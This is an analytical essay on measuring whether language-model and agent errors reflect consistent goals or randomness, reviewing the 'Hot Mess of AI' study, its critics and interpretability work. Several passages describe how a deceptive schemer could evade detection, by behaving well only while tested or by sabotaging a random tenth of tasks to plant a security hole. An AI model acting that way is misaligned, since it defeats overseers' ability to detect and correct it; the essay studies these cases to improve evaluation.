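Behaviour alone often can't show whether a deviation comes from the goal, the planner or chance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model that does something its developers didn't intend goes wrong in the same way every time or differently on each attempt, which looks easier to measure. They associate consistent errors with the pursuit of a wrong goal, and inconsistent ones with being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal.

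The research took place in summer 2025 and mainly used models from that year: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. All of them can write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Bias, variance and retries

The study uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same task many times and scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it. The bias is the gap between its average score and the target of 1. The variance is the average squared distance between its scores and their average. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by retraining a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and repeat the task. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and approaches 1 as the errors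 become completely inconsistent.

If an agent passes a single pass-or-fail test in a share p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p, the pass rate. An agent that passes 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0.

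For a set of such tests, the study divides the total variance by the total error. The result is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failure, another attempt at the same test would succeed. This helps in deciding whether to retry, but it describes only the results of the attempts, not what produced them.

### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question for the language models. In their check with o3-mini, the averages over a whole benchmark settled at around 30 samples, though the figures for individual questions might need more.

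| Task | Target | What changed between samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge) | The correct option | The random seed and, in most runs, the examples in the prompt |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | Passing every unit test | The random seed |
| Multiple-choice safety questions, for example about being shut down | The answer labelled as safe | The random seed |
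| Synthetic optimiser | The lowest point of a function | The starting point |

The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. The researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average or, for SWE-bench, by how many actions it took. For the safety questions, however, the appendix omits the multiple-choice sets that had no noticeable trend, so those results can't show how general the pattern is.

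Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. Instructing the models to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

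For the synthetic task, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They also tested ensembling, or averaging several answers, by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If a question's bias² and variance were equal, averaging 32 answers would reduce its error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try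 again.

### Three choices that determine the variance

Error-incoherence depends on which answer the investigator chooses as the target. Suppose a model gives the answer labelled as safe to a two-option question in 90% of samples. Its variance is 0.09 and its error-incoherence is 0.9. If the other answer were actually the safe one, the variance would still be 0.09, but the error-incoherence would be 0.1. Hägele and colleagues assume that no labels are wrong. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, the questions no longer had a well-defined target, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

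Error-incoherence also depends on what the investigator counts as a repetition. If the company's purchasing agent, which follows the digits of π, makes 1,000 attempts at the single task "take the cheaper offer", its error-incoherence is 0.907. But if each numbered purchase is a separate task, and repeating it means restarting the agent and running it up to that purchase again, the agent makes the same choice every time, so its error-incoherence is zero.

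Finally, the measured variance depends on what is averaged over. The GPQA and MMLU prompts normally contained a few sample questions with answers, known as few-shot examples. For each question, Hägele and colleagues drew 10 random sets of examples and took three samples with each set. If the examples influence a model's answer in a regular way, this method still counts the effect as variance.

Suppose that the right answer is A, and a model says A whenever the examples have a certain feature and B whenever they don't. Half the sets of examples have the feature. Scoring A as 1 and B as 0 gives these results:

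| Prompts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| With the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | no errors to divide |
| Without the feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once the investigator names the feature and treats the two kinds of prompt separately, the variance is zero and all the error is bias. The model hasn't changed, just as adding a clause about urgent orders to the description of the hospital's agent didn't change the agent.

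The size of the effect also depends on the measure of error. For multiple-choice questions, the study's main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distances. This divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. A probability of zero would make it infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability. If the model in the example names a single option, its error-incoherence on this measure is about 0.95 instead of 0.5. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models for probabilities instead of a single option, which should make such extreme values less common. They also report similar trends with both measures and both answer formats, so these choices affect individual figures more than the direction of the findings.

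One can separate the effect of the examples from the rest of the variance:

total variance = average variance within each set of examples + variance between the sets' averages

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. Three samples per set would be enough for a rough estimate across many questions. Hägele and colleagues report the share of GPQA questions on which a model's answer changed at least once with new seeds, new examples or both, and that share was large. But it doesn't measure how much of the variance came from the examples.

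Other research suggests that the prompt's share could be large, though it depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to variation within a model. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34% respectively. Creative tasks may not resemble science questions, however. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly separates question difficulty, prompt sensitivity and variation between runs, but with only one run per prompt, it can give only an upper limit for the prompt's share.

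*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) documents a prompt feature that causes errors. The study gave 38 models questions from a graduate economics exam, sometimes with a red herring added. The reasoning matched the reference solution in 58% of answers without the red herring and 46% with it. An investigator who mixed the two kinds of prompt without recording which was which would count part of this effect as variance.

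This argument doesn't apply to SWE-bench or the safety questions, where the researchers sampled repeatedly from the same prompt. It also doesn't apply to two other model families, Gemma3 and Llama3, on GPQA, because their prompts had no examples. A record of the random seeds might still let an observer reproduce the answers, as with the hotel's agent, but it wouldn't reveal a feature of the task that the model responds to.

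In the synthetic task, by contrast, the software always chose the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points. The study's clearest evidence that larger models become more incoherent therefore comes from networks that, apart from rounding errors, would repeat the same path exactly if run again from the same starting point.

### Does variance mean incoherence?

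In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objected that the study defines incoherence differently from the word's ordinary meaning. Under the study's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, agreed about the broken model but defended the measure as a description of how models fail. Another author accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested the term "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The later LessWrong post *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability* also adopts the narrower meaning.

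The change of name resolves the complaint about wording, but the abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* still predicts that AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The narrower term is not enough to support that prediction, because the study measures consistency one question at a time. A model that makes the same mistake whenever it is asked a given question has only bias, even if its mistakes on different questions have nothing in common. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found errors of roughly this kind when it tested whether seven models' probability judgments fit together. Some models' inconsistencies persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, but varied so much from item to item that no fixed correction would remove them.

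RobertM also objected that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small network that always stops short of the lowest point isn't pursuing a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he didn't understand the distinction between ability and propensity, but it is the familiar one between the planner and the goal. The objection holds because bias includes consistent errors, whether they come from the planner or the goal.

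A coherent model may also vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. One experiment forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Hägele and colleagues show that Sonnet 4 switches between two answers in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected, and indifference or ambiguity could explain that as well.

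Some commenters noted that choosing at random is the best strategy in certain games. This is a problem for the measure if the target is a particular move, but not if the target is the player's average winnings.

### Do larger models make less consistent errors?

RobertM argued that the original abstract emphasised the results selectively, since larger models were equally or more coherent in most experiments. He observed that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, because error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the study's main comparison.

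Those two settings, the synthetic task and a survey, are weak evidence about language models. In the survey, some of the 15 participants ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, while others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but that is evidence about people's opinions. RobertM's criticism is therefore largely right. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than a claim that larger models are often more incoherent.

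Graham and colleagues went further in October 2026, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the original study's data. One possible reason is that error-incoherence is a ratio. Suppose a small model passes a test 60% of the time and a larger one passes it 90% of the time. Two attempts by the small model get the same result 52% of the time, compared with 82% for the larger one. The larger model is more consistent by that measure, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.9 compared with 0.6.

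The same researchers tested newer models, including Anthropic's Fable, on 175 questions chosen to avoid ambiguity and indifference. They sampled each question 20 times and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The test measures disagreement between answers instead of the make-up of errors, so it isn't a replication, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that these models are coherent. But the results suggest that some of the variation in earlier studies came from the questions.

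*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when a model's repeated answers were wrong, they often converged on a single wrong answer, especially in larger models and those designed for reasoning. This seems to contradict Hägele and colleagues more directly, but both findings could be true, because the measure of convergence ignores right answers. If A is right and a model answers A half the time and B the other half, it always makes the same mistake, but its error-incoherence is still 0.5.

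### Does longer reasoning cause inconsistency?

One commenter called the finding about length trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes but give no reason to expect more consistent misalignment. But mistakes can be consistent, so making more of them doesn't automatically raise error-incoherence. If an agent's pass rate on a test falls from 60% to 30%, its error-incoherence also falls, from 0.6 to 0.3.

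Another LessWrong critic raised a more serious objection to the comparison between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, suggesting that a long chain of plausible reasoning can often justify more of the options than a short one can. If so, the pattern may come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The comparison can't rule this out, because the models determined how long each attempt was. When the researchers increased the length through the reasoning settings, error-incoherence usually fell slightly. So there is good evidence that long reasoning is associated with inconsistent errors in these models, but not that the extra reasoning causes the inconsistency.

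Separate evidence suggests that chance contributes to failures on long tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by agents from 11 model families and found that random sampling can gradually draw a capable agent away from the sequence of tool uses that usually succeeds. That conclusion assumes that random differences between runs are unrelated to anything else that affects success. The agents also failed some tasks on every run, in a way that suggests they lacked the ability to do them.

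### Would a schemer show up as bias?

RobertM's other main objection was that the study assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that behave well when tested while secretly pursuing another aim. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias.

That is true if the schemer acts on its aim during the measurements and each measurement records the outcome the schemer wants. A schemer could instead look friendly but "incoherent" while researchers are measuring it, as RobertM pointed out to another commenter. If it behaves well until the test is over, researchers will record only its unintended mistakes, which may vary from one attempt to the next.

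A schemer that acts during the test may not show up as bias either. Suppose an agent wants to leave a security hole somewhere in a company's software. To avoid attention, it sabotages one task in ten at random and makes no other mistakes. Its error on each task is 0.1, its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Over 100 tasks, however, its chance of leaving at least one hole is more than 99.99%. If the investigator treats each batch of 100 tasks as one attempt, with no sabotage as the target, the error-incoherence is about 0.00003.

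## What follows from calling deviations noise

An agent that sabotages one task in ten at random leaves no pattern in its choice of tasks, yet it sabotages them for a reason. So finding no pattern in an agent's deviations doesn't settle everything people usually want to know when they call the deviations noise. Suppose nobody has found a pattern in the company agent's 93 exceptions. Someone defending the claim that the agent has the goal might infer that no further goal explains the exceptions, that chance produced them, that they will average out over many choices, or that we can ignore them. Each inference needs an extra premise that the search for patterns doesn't supply.

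### No further goal explains them

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has found a pattern in the exceptions.
2. If a further goal explained the exceptions, it would have given them a pattern, and somebody would have found it.
3. So no further goal explains the exceptions.

Premise 2 is false. Every search can miss a pattern, and by Chaitin's theorem, we can't even prove that none is left in a long record. A goal can also require deviations that have no pattern. Suppose the agent wants every supplier to keep bidding, so it accepts the more expensive offer on about a tenth of its orders, chosen at random. The goal would explain all of these exceptions, even though they have no pattern.

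To repair the argument, the defender has to name a goal and work out which exceptions it would have produced. Suppose someone suspects that the agent favours one supplier, which made the more expensive offer on 200 of the 1,000 orders. If the agent accepted a quarter of those 200 offers, about 50 of the exceptions would be purchases from that supplier. If only 19 are, which is about the supplier's share of all orders, the agent almost certainly does not have a preference that strong, since the chance of seeing so few would be less than one in a million. It could still have a weaker one. An agent that accepted 12% of the supplier's expensive offers would have produced about 24 such exceptions, and 1,000 purchases are too few to distinguish that from no preference.

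### Chance produced them

Deviations can be deterministic even when nobody can find a pattern in them. This is true of an agent whose deviations follow the digits of π, and of one whose deviations come from a good pseudorandom generator. A failed search for a pattern therefore doesn't show that the deviations are due to chance.

The missing premise concerns how the agent works. Suppose the hotel's software draws a new number from a physical source of randomness before every purchase. An engineer can give the agent the same order repeatedly, changing only the number. If the agent sometimes takes the cheaper offer and sometimes the more expensive one, the draw decides between them, so the inference to chance is sound for that order. But that conclusion comes from the engineer's experiment. The search for patterns adds only some reassurance that the source of randomness was working.

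### They will average out

This argument has an intermediate step:

1. Nobody has found a pattern in the exceptions.
2. So the exceptions are independent of one another and equally likely on every purchase.
3. Independent exceptions average out over many choices.
4. So these exceptions will average out.

Premise 3 is true only in the sense that the share of purchases that are exceptions becomes more stable as purchases accumulate. Errors cancel if they go in both directions, as when a buyer overestimates some prices and underestimates others, but every one of the agent's exceptions raises its costs. In 10,000 purchases there would be about 930 overpayments, with nothing to offset them. If the exceptions are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.093 × 0.907), or about 29, so there is about a 95% chance that the company will see between 873 and 987 of them.

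The argument fails at the step from 1 to 2, because exceptions can occur together. The table compares three agents that all deviate at an average rate of 9.3%.

| How exceptions occur in 10,000 choices | Average number | Standard deviation | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 930 | 29 | 873 to 987 |
| In blocks of 100, each all exceptions or none | 930 | 290 | 400 to 1,500 |
| All at once or not at all | 930 | 2,904 | 0 or 10,000 |

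Blocks of 100 could arise if 100 companies ran copies of one agent on the same series of orders. If every copy read π from the beginning, all 100 would overpay on order 32 and none would on the 31 orders before it, though each company's own record would still look like noise.

A much weaker connection between exceptions has a similar effect. If the exceptions on any two purchases have a correlation r, the variance of their number in n purchases is

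n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where p is the rate of exceptions. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation over 10,000 purchases is about 292, ten times the figure for independent exceptions. The blocks of 100 would at least average out eventually. Over a million purchases, the standard deviation of their share would fall from 2.9 percentage points to 0.29. With a correlation of 0.01 between every pair, it would stay at about 2.9 points however many purchases the agent made.

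The record may not show such a correlation. Suppose the company occasionally replaces the model behind its agent, and the exception rate varies between versions, with a mean of 9.3% and a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. Under any one version, exceptions occur independently at that version's rate, so they look exactly like tosses of a biased coin. No test on that version's purchases could reveal that the next version might deviate 6% or 12% of the time.

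The inference therefore requires that the rate stay the same and that nothing can make many purchases go wrong together. The hotel's agent meets both conditions if it keeps the same model, handles each order separately and gets a new physical draw each time. If 1,000 of its next 10,000 orders are for fresh food, the same proportion as before, the hotel can expect 930 exceptions, give or take about 37. The margin is narrower than 57 because the hotel knows which orders carry most of the risk.

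### They can be ignored

Exceptions that nobody can predict may still be worth attending to, because they can be very expensive. If the 93 exceptions cost an average of $2 each, the company has lost $186. If one of them was an order for machinery on which the offers differed by $50,000, it has lost far more, and the lack of a pattern makes the next such loss harder to prevent.

Past losses are also a poor guide to future losses if somebody else discovers the rule. A supplier who worked out when the agent would accept the more expensive offer could raise his price on exactly those orders. Each exception would then cost more, even though exceptions would be no more frequent.

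The defender needs a limit on the damage the exceptions can do, whatever explains them. Suppose the agent buys only pens, and no two offers ever differ by more than ten cents. Then 93 exceptions cost at most $9.30, and an agent that got all 1,000 purchases wrong would waste at most $100. The company can reasonably ignore the 93 exceptions, even if they follow an obvious pattern. But if it is thinking of letting the same agent buy machinery, it should look into them, because they may be evidence of how the agent will choose when more money is at stake.

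### Doesn't all science discard noise?

If deviations are noise only relative to a model, a language and an observer, a physicist who fits a curve to her measurements may seem to have no right to ignore the scatter around it. In that case, the argument would prove too much.

But for prediction she needs to be confident only of the relative claim, that nothing she knows and can compute would improve on the curve's forecasts. This can be true even if someone who had tracked every vibration of the laboratory floor could also predict the scatter. Her predictions therefore don't depend on anyone establishing that the scatter has no pattern in any language.

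In an unusually explicit example from neural network research, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weights of a small language model into many simple pieces. For each input, they looked for the few pieces the model needs to produce its output. They also wanted the output to hold when any combination of the other pieces was removed, including combinations an adversary chose to disrupt it. They point out that this demand can be too strict, because the adversary can sometimes exploit random interference from otherwise inactive circuits.

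Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the inactive circuits contribute a little to the output. They would usually leave them out anyway, because the description is then far shorter and still predicts the model's behaviour in almost every case that matters to them. They also suggest training a version with an adjustable cut-off, which would give short, rough descriptions or longer, more accurate ones. The accuracy the reader wants would then explicitly determine what counts as negligible.

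Scientific practice therefore justifies an accountant in budgeting for exceptions at a rate of 9.3% as long as conditions stay the same, but not in concluding that the agent has no other aims. That conclusion is a claim about what the agent would do in conditions nobody has recorded.

### Noise as a claim about causes

Another objection is that whether the 93 exceptions are noise depends on what caused them, not on whether they can be compressed. The hiss on a telephone line, for example, is noise because it comes from the line and not from the speaker, and it would still be noise if a short program could reproduce it.

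This fairly describes one thing people mean by "noise", and it is a reason not to rely on the record alone. Levine uses smoke and fire to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Seeing smoke makes it more likely that there is a fire, but making smoke with a machine doesn't. Such an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. He also imagines wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. Nobody would have learned this by watching the thermostat in its usual surroundings, where it seems to pursue a temperature.

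Researchers can use interventions to learn things about the purchasing agent that its record doesn't show. If its exceptions fell mostly on Fridays, the cause might be the day, or it might be that Friday's orders were larger. An experimenter could resubmit the same orders with different dates. If the exceptions stayed with the large orders, the date would not be their cause. Researchers can also intervene inside a model through activation patching, which replaces part of its internal activity with the values from a different input. Levine recommends this because a signal inside a network may predict what the network does without influencing it.

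If changing a random draw changes the agent's choice, the draw is a cause of the exception. But this is also true if the agent uses the draw to keep its suppliers bidding, so the intervention doesn't show whether the exception serves a purpose.

The experimenter also has to decide what to intervene on, which again involves choosing a language. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a map that translates the network's internal states into steps of the algorithm. She then copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm.

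"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network passes the causal abstraction test for every algorithm if any map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables is allowed. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched an algorithm for a grammatical task in 100% of the interventions when the map was complicated enough.

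The problem goes away if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. But the result then depends on the assumption that networks store information in that simple form, and some evidence suggests they don't always. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the complexity of the map should count against an explanation, much as the length of a translator counts against a language with the answer built in. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh that complexity against accuracy.

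### Reading the vocabulary off the weights

If the difficulty is choosing a language, someone with access to the agent's weights might propose describing the deviations in the agent's own terms. For example, if the network represents some orders as "risky" and treats them differently, an investigator could look for a pattern using that category, which he would not have invented himself.

The usual tool for finding such terms is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of "features" and describes the model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few of them. If the features belonged to the model itself, retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tried this on part of Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were the same (*Sparse Autoencoders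 Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

The size of the dictionary also affects which features are found. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones miss, and that many features in larger dictionaries are combinations of features from a smaller one. They suggest either looking for a different method or choosing the size that suits the task.

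In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, had little effect, and removing them damaged the reconstruction of the model's activity much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. It would be natural to dismiss the unstable features as noise.

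Yet the unstable features do have a pattern. Individual features rarely recur, but together they occupy much the same region of the model's activity space in every run. The autoencoders seem to divide this region differently each time. A researcher who compared features one by one would see only noise and miss the regularity that comparing whole regions reveals.

Many explanations may fit a network even when researchers have complete access to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to decide whether exactly one of its two inputs was a 1. The network was small enough for them to check every part. They found 85 circuits in it that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations per circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't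 reduce these to one. Networks trained on several tasks allowed fewer interpretations, so large models may be less ambiguous than this example, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears.

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues has a better claim to describe the network in its own terms, because its pieces add up to the actual weights. It also requires that unused pieces be removable in any combination, which rules out inventing a separate piece for every input that reproduces the right output for that input alone. Such pieces would match the model perfectly on the inputs used but explain nothing, like an attribution that lists the 93 exceptions.

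They showed how useful such a vocabulary can be by changing one piece and altering which emoticons the model predicted. But they don't claim to have found the only correct division. When an adversary searched for harmful ways to remove supposedly unimportant pieces, the divergence in the model's output was 0.83 with 20 search steps and 40.2 with 320, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. They also want a simple account of the computation, but they measure the simplicity of the weights in use, and they say no principled measure of the account's simplicity exists yet.

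A goal may not be entirely inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to look for something yellow and has no notion of cheese. An observer can correctly predict that it will find the cheese, but only because the cheese is the yellow thing in its maze.

The evidence so far suggests that a vocabulary derived from the network's weights is useful but not privileged. Its advantage over one made up while looking at the exceptions is that an investigator can fix it beforehand. If describing the exceptions in terms of the network's own features saved 20 bits, that would therefore be strong evidence of a pattern, even if another vocabulary would have worked equally well.

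### A noise claim that someone can check

A claim that deviations are noise becomes checkable once it states the goal model, the vocabulary, the side information, the computing limit, the tests, and the size of pattern that the tests would have caught. "The other 93 choices are just noise" might become:

> We assumed that the agent takes the cheaper offer, with independent exceptions at a rate of 9.3%. We had the prices and the order book for purchases 1 to 1,000, but not the agent's code, weights or random seeds. Before looking at the exceptions, we chose a standard file compressor and 20 yes-or-no labels from the order book, such as "urgent", each of which applies to about half the orders. We found no pattern in an hour on one computer. We would have noticed any regularity that let the compressor save 20 bits, and we had a 90% chance of noticing a label that changed the rate of exceptions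 by 8 percentage points.

The last figure comes from the following calculation. When a label divides 1,000 orders in half, the difference between the two halves' exception rates has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. If the investigators treat a difference of more than three standard deviations as a pattern, testing 20 labels will give them at least one false alarm about 5% of the time. They would detect a true difference of 8 points, say 13.3% against 5.3%, about nine times out of ten, but would usually miss a true difference of 3 points.

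Other people can repeat these tests, add labels, or spend more than an hour. They can also test the claim on new purchases. If the agent and its orders stay the same, the next 1,000 purchases should contain between about 67 and 119 exceptions 95% of the time. A count well outside that range would be evidence against a fixed rate with independent exceptions, even if nobody could identify the pattern.
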